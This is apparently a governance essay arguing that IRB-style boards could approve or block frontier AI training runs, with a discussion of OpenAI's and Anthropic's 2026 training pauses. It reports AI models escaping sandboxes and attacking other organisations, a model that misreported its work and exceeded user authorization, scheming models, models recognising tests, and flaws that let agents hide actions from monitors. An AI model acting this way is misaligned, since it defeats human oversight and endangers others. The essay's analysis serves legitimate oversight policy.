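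No committee can meet fast enough to decide alone when to pause a training run. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system raising a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). The monitoring adds an estimated 20 percent to the cost of running the monitored models. Under the September guidelines, training also pauses automatically if nobody acknowledges a priority alert in time.

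Software and staff should therefore stop the run, and the board should decide whether it can restart, as under the Common Rule. Within days, the engineers who stopped it will be under pressure to decide that everything is fine, because thousands of expensive chips will be sitting idle.

If the board had to approve every restart of a training run, engineers would have a reason to dismiss alerts quickly. They should be free to restart after a false alarm, as long as they record why they thought it was false. The board could check a sample of these decisions and require its approval for a restart only after a real breach.

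### What training shares with human research

A good argument for copying the IRB is that it is better to stop a dangerous experiment before it starts than to compensate its victims. David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches, resigned and criticized the company for relying on "iterative deployment", in which it releases models and strengthens safeguards as problems appear. He wants precautions closer to those in aviation and nuclear power, according to The Business Times' *‘Time for trial and error is over’*. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down.

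Iterative deployment reveals faults that appear only when millions of people use a product, and a developer can fix a rude chatbot in an afternoon. But it is a terrible way to find out whether a model will attack other companies.

As in medical research, the person who decides whether to go ahead also has an interest in doing so. Months before OpenAI's models escaped their testing environments and attacked other organisations, two employees warned top executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. Frenkel, Volz and Freedman report in *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* that the executives ignored them, and a summary of the article attributes this to release deadlines. An independent board could have refused to let the tests start.

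Even an honest and careful developer will tend to accept more risk than the people outside it would, because it gets most of the profit from a successful run and bears only part of the damage from a bad one. The developer does still have a lot to lose from a disaster, and OpenAI has paused its own training more than once.

A third, practical similarity is that a training run has a definable start, when someone assigns the chips and launches it, so the board knows when it must decide. The boundary between one run and the next is less clear. After cancelling the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI hoped to put the same base model through more reinforcement learning, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*. A developer could split our 90-day run into nine short ones and claim that each was too small to need approval. The board should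 therefore add up all the training a model has had since its last review.

### Models at work before release

A board that reviewed models only before release could miss the most dangerous ones. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, expect developers to use their most advanced models internally first, and perhaps never to release some of them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a model that can do their work helps a company build its next model sooner. The company might keep such a model to itself because selling it would give competitors the same help.

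Stix and colleagues worry especially about a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. If the company used it for AI research, the model could influence how its successors were built or tested. A later review of the product on sale might find nothing wrong with it, even though the company's own systems already contained months of the model's work. This danger is still speculative. But checking the model before giving it that job would be much easier than checking all of its work afterwards.

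Existing law may already cover some internal use of AI models. Stix and colleagues examined more than 20 passed and proposed legal texts in the United States and the European Union, and thought that in most cases "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. Companies would no doubt prefer a narrower reading. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI applies its risk process to released models, and to internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that arise when a model evades oversight.

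Stix and colleagues recommend that each company set up an internal deployment board, supported by a technical team, to supervise these decisions. But even review before internal deployment can be too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, during testing and before any internal deployment.

A board knows the least about a model before training starts, but it can address this by asking different questions at different times. Before training, it should ask whether the sandbox would contain the model even if it turned out to be much more capable than expected. Before internal deployment, it can examine the model itself, using test results and a record of its behaviour during training.

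### What drug regulators can take for granted

Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, doubt that AI is ready for "approval regulation", in which a regulator makes a company test its product and then uses the results to decide whether it can continue. The power to require tests and the power to refuse approval support each other. A company tests more thoroughly because the regulator is harder to convince than its own managers, and the regulator can insist on good tests because the company needs its approval. An AI board should have both powers. The Bayview board could have refused the hexamethonium study, but it never asked for animal data on inhaling the drug.

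Most of the cost of approval regulation comes from the required tests, not from the regulator's decision. The 168 days in the illustration could therefore be a small part of the burden.

This system works for drugs partly because a drug is a particular molecule, so regulators can use data from thousands of patients to evaluate the same product. But a customer can change an AI model's risks by retraining it or connecting it to new tools, without creating an obviously new product.

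Drug regulators also know many of the injuries to look for, such as liver damage, and have large trials to measure how often they happen. A frontier developer may do a particular run only once, and nobody knows exactly what it will produce. Thezvi reports that OpenAI found in internal testing that GPT-6.1 Astra was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and more willing to go beyond what users had authorized. A board that read the plans before the run probably could not have predicted this.

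Defenders of AI review can fairly reply that the first human trial of a drug is uncertain too, which is why researchers start with small doses. A developer could likewise train in stages and test the model after each one, which would reduce the problem but not solve it. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a model may behave well because it recognizes a test, and that testers tend to look for dangers they have already imagined. Before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, regulators' stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. Carpenter and Ezell think the lack of established signs of catastrophic risk may be the biggest obstacle to approval regulation for AI.

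#### Expertise and trade secrets

A board also needs people who understand frontier training, and most of them work for a few developers. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022, according to Carpenter and Ezell, and AI has nothing comparable. Some experts do work outside these companies. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors, including Apollo Research, which planned to put a team of six inside the company for four months, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

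Having six people spend four months on one important assessment is reasonable, but that would be much too slow for every new model, since OpenAI was preparing GPT-6.1 Astra for release within weeks of GPT-6 Astra. Reviewers would have to stay at the company permanently or reserve full reviews for the runs most likely to produce something new.

The same agreements weaken the objection about trade secrets. Depending on what an assessment needs, OpenAI gives the assessors access to checkpoints, source code and training data. It can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its published reports, but it can't request cuts merely because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. thezvi complains that this falls short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive had promised. The arrangement still shows that a developer can share its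 secrets with outsiders when it wants to. Drug companies have long given regulators large amounts of confidential data because they can't sell their drugs otherwise.

#### Enforcement and rivals

The government has no grants to withhold from frontier developers, so the FDA's leverage over drug companies is a better precedent. Drug companies make more money from new drugs than from old ones and will need the FDA's approval again. A licence to release AI models would give a regulator similar leverage, but only over models that developers want to sell. The law would have to control training or internal deployment directly to cover models that developers keep for themselves. Carpenter and Ezell think that data-centre operators could detect undeclared frontier runs because the runs use so much computation. Such detection, like Belfield's plan, depends on frontier training still needing huge data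 centres.

A board should also be wary of approving a run in return for a promise of later tests. Carpenter and Ezell note that by 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies of drugs the FDA approved in 2008. It would be safer to withhold approval for the next stage until the results arrive.

The most difficult objection is that rivals may not wait. If only one company has a binding board, it could lose customers and staff because of a 28-day delay while a less careful competitor trains a similar model. A law that applied to every developer in the country would largely remove this disadvantage against domestic rivals. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan to create a joint body for safety standards by early 2027, according to thezvi, which could help them agree on common rules without a law.

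Foreign developers would still be free to go ahead. Carpenter and Ezell find some reason to hope that other countries would follow in the history of drug regulation, where Europe began with looser rules and moved towards stricter American ones. But a foreign drug company needs American approval to sell to Americans, while a foreign government can train a model for its own use without anyone's approval. Refusing a dangerous run would protect people from that run, but it might only delay a similar model being trained elsewhere.

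Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval regulation for AI. The United States began regulating most drugs in 1906 but did not review them before sale until the 1930s. AI regulators could also start with reporting and testing, and learn from them. Carpenter and Ezell admit that the problem with waiting is that the first severe accident might be hard to recover from.

### What to keep, redesign and drop

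The veto is the most useful part of the federal rule to copy. A training run should not start without the board's approval, and the developer's leaders should not be able to overrule a refusal. The duty to give written reasons should also carry over, because the developer needs to know what to fix. The exemptions for low-risk work should be kept too, so that the board doesn't spend its time on small models that raise little concern.

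The rule's membership requirements need the most redesign, followed by its grounds for approval. A board of company engineers that considered only risks to research subjects would be worse than no board, since the developer could advertise its approval as proof of safety. Yearly review is too infrequent for a 90-day run, so the board should review the model at set stages of training and again before internal deployment.

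A version of the federal rule for training runs should replace individual consent and the exclusion of long-range effects with public accountability and a fixed list of harms. It should also remove the freedom to take a refused project to another board, because a developer could keep applying until some board approved a run that endangered people everywhere. Developers should instead be able to appeal to one designated body, with a deadline for its decision, and the run should stay blocked until that body rules.

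## AI review boards in practice, from pilots, interviews and company records

Committees already review AI projects at universities, hospitals, banks and technology companies, and some can refuse a project. Most of the evidence about these committees comes from people who run them or submit projects to them. Managers at the frontier developers stopped and restarted training several times in 2026, apparently without needing anyone else's consent.

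### Stanford's hold on grant money

Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021), in *ESR*, describe the Ethics and Society Review, a panel they set up at Stanford University to consider the harms that IRBs leave out. Stanford's IRB does not treat research on an algorithm as research on human subjects, so it never reviews most of the university's AI research. The panel looked at risks to society, to groups within it and to the rest of the world, including the long-range effects that the Common Rule excludes from IRB review.

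The panel had leverage because a university AI institute agreed not to release a grant until the researchers had completed the review. Applicants wrote a short statement of their project's risks and how they would address them. The panel added the requirement to address risks because early applicants tended to name a risk and then argue that it was unlikely.

The institute first chose the proposals it wanted to fund. At least two professors then read each proposal, one from a related field and one with a different perspective, and rated their concern from 1 to 5. The panel met to discuss the most worrying projects. Its members came from departments as far apart as computer science and anthropology, but it included nobody from the communities the research might affect, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation.

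In about a year the panel reviewed six large grants and 35 small "seed" grants. It sent back all six large ones and ten of the small ones, three of them more than once. It eventually supported all 41. Like the hospital board that Chlebowski studied, the panel refused nothing, so its value depends on what it changed.

One of the large grants was for AI tutors. The panel asked whether schools would use them to replace teachers. It also worried that a system rewarded for keeping students engaged would focus on those easiest to keep, at the expense of poorer students who drop out more often. The researchers promised to design the tutors on the assumption that a teacher was in the room, test them with diverse groups of students, and consult experts on educational equity. The first promise constrains the design, and the researchers made it before building anything.

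Another team wanted to build a sensor that measures stress at work, which an oppressive employer could use to spy on staff. When the panel sent the proposal back, the researchers replied with plans for protecting their data but did not say what should happen once companies sold the technology. They then promised to explain the sensor's privacy features in every paper they published about it. The panel accepted this, though such explanations seem unlikely to stop an employer from misusing the sensor.

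Bernstein and colleagues surveyed the lead researchers on the 35 small grants, and 23 replied. Of those, 58 percent said the review had influenced their project's design, and all were willing to go through it again. The panel had sent back only ten of the grants, so at least three of the researchers who reported an influence had passed without having to respond to the panel. Writing the statement or reading the panel's comments may have been enough to make them change something.

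The survey cannot show that the changes prevented any harm. Nobody had measured the researchers' attitudes beforehand, and a few had applied to the programme because they liked the idea of an ethics review. One of the paper's authors was also a dean who supervised some of the researchers and panelists, though she did not analyse the data. The unanimous support is hard to interpret, since Gray's survey of IRBs found that people had a lower opinion of boards that made more demands.

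The panel had less power than the delay in funding suggests, because the institute kept the final decision and could have funded a project that the panel opposed. A researcher could also have done the work with other money. The arrangement resembles the Public Health Service's 1966 policy, which made review a condition of grants before the government had clearly made a committee's refusal binding.

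Frontier developers don't depend on university grants, but Bernstein and colleagues suggest that a company could attach a similar review to another resource, such as permission to hire staff. For a training run, the obvious resource is chips. A company could withhold them until its board had finished its review, which would be much harder for a research team to evade than a request to fill in a form.

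Reviewing research at publication is easier to organize but comes late. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, rejected one paper on ethical grounds in 2021 and accepted several others on conditions, according to *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review* (2026). ICLR, another large conference, screened 190 papers with ethics flags in 2023. A rejection might discourage the next team, but the authors have already built the system, and a company that never submits a paper avoids this review.

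### Algorithm boards in hospitals and banks

Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort (2024), in *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance*, interviewed 17 people who work with AI or data science. Eight worked at organisations with a committee that reviews algorithms, and five of those committees could decide whether a project went ahead:

| Sector | Boards | How they decide |
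|---|---|---|
| Finance | 2 | Both by consensus |
| Health | 4 | One by majority vote, one unanimously, one through its co-chairs; one only advises |
| Technology | 1 | Only advises |
| Government | 1 | Only advises |

All the boards with a veto were in finance and health, which already had strict regulators and a habit of checking things before using them. Banks already employed people to find faults in financial models, so those employees could check AI too. Ten of the 17 people said that fitting AI review into existing procedures helped it succeed, more than named any other factor.

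The technology company's board most closely resembles one a frontier developer might have, and it had no power to make decisions. This is only one example, but it fits the suspicion that companies without a tradition of outside regulation would prefer a board that advises to one that can veto.

Nobody in the study thought an IRB was enough to ensure that an organisation used AI responsibly. Six participants gave reasons, though Hadley and colleagues later describe this group as "more than half" of the participants. The six said that IRBs review only research, that data projects are often exempt, and that IRBs are not designed to monitor a system for years after an organisation starts using it. They also said that IRBs are unpopular and little known outside North America.

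Most of these complaints are about what IRBs cover. They are a good reason for a hospital not to rely on its IRB alone to review new diagnostic software. But a board with a different remit could have the same power to refuse, so they are a weak reason to reject the IRB's veto as a model.

The boards' review times varied widely. One financial company could approve low-risk projects almost instantly, but took between two weeks and a month to review complicated ones. At one health organisation, the whole process could take more than a year for a tool that worked with electronic health records, with several checkpoints of three to seven weeks each. Even the financial company's slower reviews were quicker than the 42-day median for full-board IRB approval.

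Money was the most common difficulty. Thirteen of the 17 described a tension between responsible AI and profit, and seven said that people saw governance as losing the company money because it slowed development. Three worried that the people and committees responsible for governance would be vulnerable in an economic downturn. One said these staff were often among the first to lose their jobs, because companies judged them by measures such as how much code they wrote.

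Six people said support from the organisation's leaders was important, and three of them thought it mattered most because it tends to bring staff, money and attention. They are probably right, but relying on that support is a weakness, because a board that works only while the chief executive likes it offers the least protection when she badly wants a project it opposes. Two people, from finance and health care, said however that their organisations would not compromise on governance even when it was expensive.

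Four organisations gave one person, such as a chief AI officer, the power to approve algorithms. This made decisions faster and made it clear who was responsible. But one person may know too little, have too much to do or have a conflict of interest, and the arrangement can collapse when that person leaves. Most of these objections would apply equally to a chief executive who decides alone whether to restart a training run.

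Hadley and colleagues conclude that review boards are among the more effective ways to govern AI inside an organisation. Their evidence is mainly the opinion of people who already cared about the subject, some of whom they recruited at a conference on fairness and accountability. The boards struggled to define success. Some counted reviews and approvals, and one finance board measured success by the absence of public failures. Hadley and colleagues also write that IRBs have been "proven" to make research subjects safer, a good deal stronger claim than Abbott and Grady's review of 43 studies of IRBs supports.

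### Boards at the large technology companies

Google DeepMind has used an internal committee to review research projects and some releases. Its members know the work well, but they are company employees, so outsiders have no say in its reviews.

Meta's Oversight Board is made up of outsiders, and its decisions about individual posts on Facebook and Instagram bind the company unless following them would break the law. The board shows that a large technology company will sometimes let outsiders overrule it. But restoring one post has almost no effect on Meta's business, and the board's recommendations about wider policy are only advice. Meta would have much more to lose if outsiders could cancel a training run. The board also usually acts after Meta has made its own decision, and a review at that stage would be too late if a model had already escaped.

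OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee comes closer to reviewing frontier models. The board of directors created it in 2024, weeks after the company's top safety executive resigned and OpenAI effectively disbanded his team, according to Gulf News' *New committee will spend 90 days evaluating the safeguards*. Chief executive Sam Altman was one of its first members, so he helped oversee his own work.

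That September, OpenAI announced that the committee would become an independent committee of the board with authority to delay launches over safety concerns (Peters, *OpenAI is launching an ‘independent’ safety board*). According to OpenAI's own account from November 2026, a committee of its parent foundation's board oversees safety decisions, but the company makes them.

A power to delay launches is valuable, and committee members who are independent of management can use it against the chief executive's wishes. It differs from an IRB's veto because a launch presumably goes ahead unless the committee objects, whereas a study stays blocked until the IRB approves it. It also doesn't cover restarting a training run, so a committee with only this power would have to wait until the training was over to act.

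### Who restarted OpenAI's training

OpenAI's pauses began immediately after the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, when the company stopped frontier models in its research clusters from doing work that could run code or reach the internet through tools, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It then examined each kind of work separately and decided what could safely resume.

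By 18 August OpenAI had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and was holding back its largest planned run. It said the extra security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A large share of the training and testing of Astra, its next model, was still waiting to move to safer systems. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research first, a sensible priority that an outside board might well have asked for.

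Altman presented the pause as OpenAI's own decision. He said it followed from a commitment to step in when models improved faster than the company could keep them safe, according to EdexLive's *OpenAI pauses some frontier AI training as model capabilities accelerate*. OpenAI's post on the pause explains which staff should stop a run after a serious alert, but mentions no board committee or outside body that had to agree before training restarted.

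OpenAI restarted its largest run on 28 August. Its *path to astra* explains that the company had held the run back while setting higher standards for the safety and security of the training environment. Officials told reporters on 1 September that they were still holding back some smaller experiments, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says upcoming model is so capable it requires stronger guardrails*. OpenAI therefore wrote the standards, applied them to its own run and announced the restart afterwards.

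On 20 September, 23 days after that restart, a research model in training got round the controls meant to keep it offline and reached a public chatbot. The monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, but staff took about two and a half more hours to stop the run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Staff have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm after a highest-priority alert, so if this was one, they missed the deadline by about two hours.

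The incident shows that the August repairs were incomplete. It does not prove that OpenAI was wrong to restart its largest run, since the model that escaped may have come from a different run. OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, and had teams of AI agents try to break out of its research systems. The agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes, move between systems and reach the live internet.

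OpenAI fixed the flaws and restarted on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. The company said it had found no route to the internet that an agent could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This does not rule out harder routes, which a highly capable model might be able to exploit.

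OpenAI published its explanation of the restart, *Securing our frontier model training environment*, on 23 October, three weeks after training resumed. By then, outsiders who disagreed with the decision could only criticize it. The post is still useful because other developers can use it to look for the same flaws in their own systems.

METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research organisations, had examined OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. On 22 October they reported several weaknesses, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI told them it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An IRB could have withheld approval until someone had verified them.

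The pauses can be summarized as follows:

| What OpenAI stopped | When it restarted | Who announced the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for deployment | After two weeks | OpenAI |
| Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run | 28 August | OpenAI |
| Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Training resumed on 1 October | OpenAI |

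OpenAI's directors could presumably have tried to prevent any of these restarts, since they can dismiss the chief executive. But dismissal is a clumsy way to stop a training run, and when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023, he was back within days.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman, called OpenAI's September delay a good decision in WBOI's *OpenAI stops training latests models, citing safety concerns* (2026), but questioned whether companies "locked in a race" would weigh the risks as the public would like. She also said there was no settled science of how to develop AI safely, so all the companies were improvising. An outside board would have to improvise too, but it would not be competing to develop AI.

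OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakob Pachocki, also told reporters in August that there was "an incredible feeling of urgency" to prepare for similar progress outside OpenAI, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This is a decent reason to strengthen defences quickly, but a company would also give it as a reason for ending a pause early. Only somebody outside the company could judge whether the urgency was being used to justify better defences or a shorter pause.

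The best evidence for internal review is OpenAI's decision to scrap the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The decision came after its safety staff found that the model sometimes continued with work without asking permission and misreported what it had done. Saachi Jain, who heads safety systems, told the *Wall Street Journal* that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The company had strong commercial reasons to release it, so its staff were evidently able to deliver an unwelcome answer. But the company was also under close public scrutiny after two escapes, and we don't know whether the same staff would have persuaded it under less scrutiny.

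OpenAI deserves credit for publishing facts that embarrassed it, but it was reporting on itself, and its posts mostly cover the times it stopped. They don't show how often someone asked for a pause and was refused, or whether anyone objected to the restarts. Reporters revealed that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring before the July attack. An IRB would have recorded the dispute in minutes that federal officials could inspect.

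OpenAI has announced the most pauses, but that doesn't show it is the most dangerous developer. A company that never looked for escapes, or kept quiet about them, would announce far fewer.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic also paused some training in 2026. It wrote on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and had paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for several weeks. Here too, the company made the decision and announced it itself. The outside trust helps choose the company's directors, but that did not give it a vote on whether an environment could reopen.

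Anthropic's safety policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company did not have adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

A good argument for the change is that less careful rivals may train the same dangerous models while a responsible company waits. A pledge that the company would break under pressure might also be worse than no pledge, because other people might rely on it.

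But the condition makes a pause least likely when the race is closest, which is when developers are most tempted to cut corners. It also shows how little a voluntary pledge resembles an IRB's veto. Anthropic could rewrite its own pledge, whereas a university that finds the Common Rule inconvenient has to persuade the government to change it, at least for its federally funded research.

Anthropic chose to pause in August even though it had dropped the pledge. Whether a company has made a formal commitment is therefore a poor guide to what it will do. The main value of a commitment is that outsiders can tell when the company breaks it, and Anthropic's new policy leaves them less to check.

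### Federal testing and the White House accord

The American government has so far asked developers to cooperate. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a voluntary scheme for the government to examine frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Developers can decline to take part, and the examination comes after the training run, so the scheme could not have prevented either of OpenAI's escapes.

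Government testing can uncover useful facts even when the tester has no veto. In simulations, the UK's AI Security Institute found that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than two earlier OpenAI models to carry out unauthorized supply-chain attacks, which reach a victim by tampering with something it relies on, such as software from a supplier. A regulator could have used that result to demand changes, but a voluntary tester has to rely on the developer or its customers to act on it.

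On 29 September Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page accord. The National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* describes four layers of control that each company should have:

- internal controls that monitor what models can do, and how they behave, during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work and whether staff fix the problems they find
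- an independent outside auditor or evaluator that also assesses the controls
- an independent committee of the company's board of directors that oversees the auditors' reports and makes sure the company deals with them.

The accord covers training as well as deployment, which is an improvement on testing models only before release. It also reflects the sound principle that managers shouldn't be the only judges of their own controls. Companies already use outside auditors and board committees to check their accounts, and Hadley and colleagues' interviewees thought AI review worked best when it fitted an organisation's existing procedures.

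None of the four layers is a decision to approve or refuse a training run. The auditor checks whether the company's controls work as intended, which even weak controls can do. For example, if a developer plans to check its sandbox once a month, an auditor could confirm that it does so, even if the model could escape in an afternoon.

The board committee receives reports about problems and follows them up, so nothing has to wait for its consent. It looks more powerful because directors can give managers orders, but its members are also directors of the company that stands to profit. A university's IRB has a similar conflict of interest, but it at least has an outside member and a binding veto.

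The accord has no penalties and no agency to supervise it. It leaves open the choice of auditors and the technical standards, though the companies promised to meet regularly to develop standards. If each company chooses and pays its own auditor, auditors will face the same temptation as commercial IRBs.

On 4 October Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, which the government had set up by late October to coordinate federal AI policy. It was due to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by early February 2027. Neither task involves approving training runs.

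As of November, no one had settled who would do the audits. In Desai (2026), *Schellman CEO*, the head of a company that sells AI assurance services complained of a "giant loophole" in the accord and asked who would audit the auditors. Her firm could profit from stricter requirements for auditors, but her question is fair. GAO once registered a made-up review board with the government, and an AI company could similarly call almost anyone an independent auditor if no one had to check.

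OpenAI signed its agreements with four independent assessors that same month, at least a month after it had resumed frontier training.
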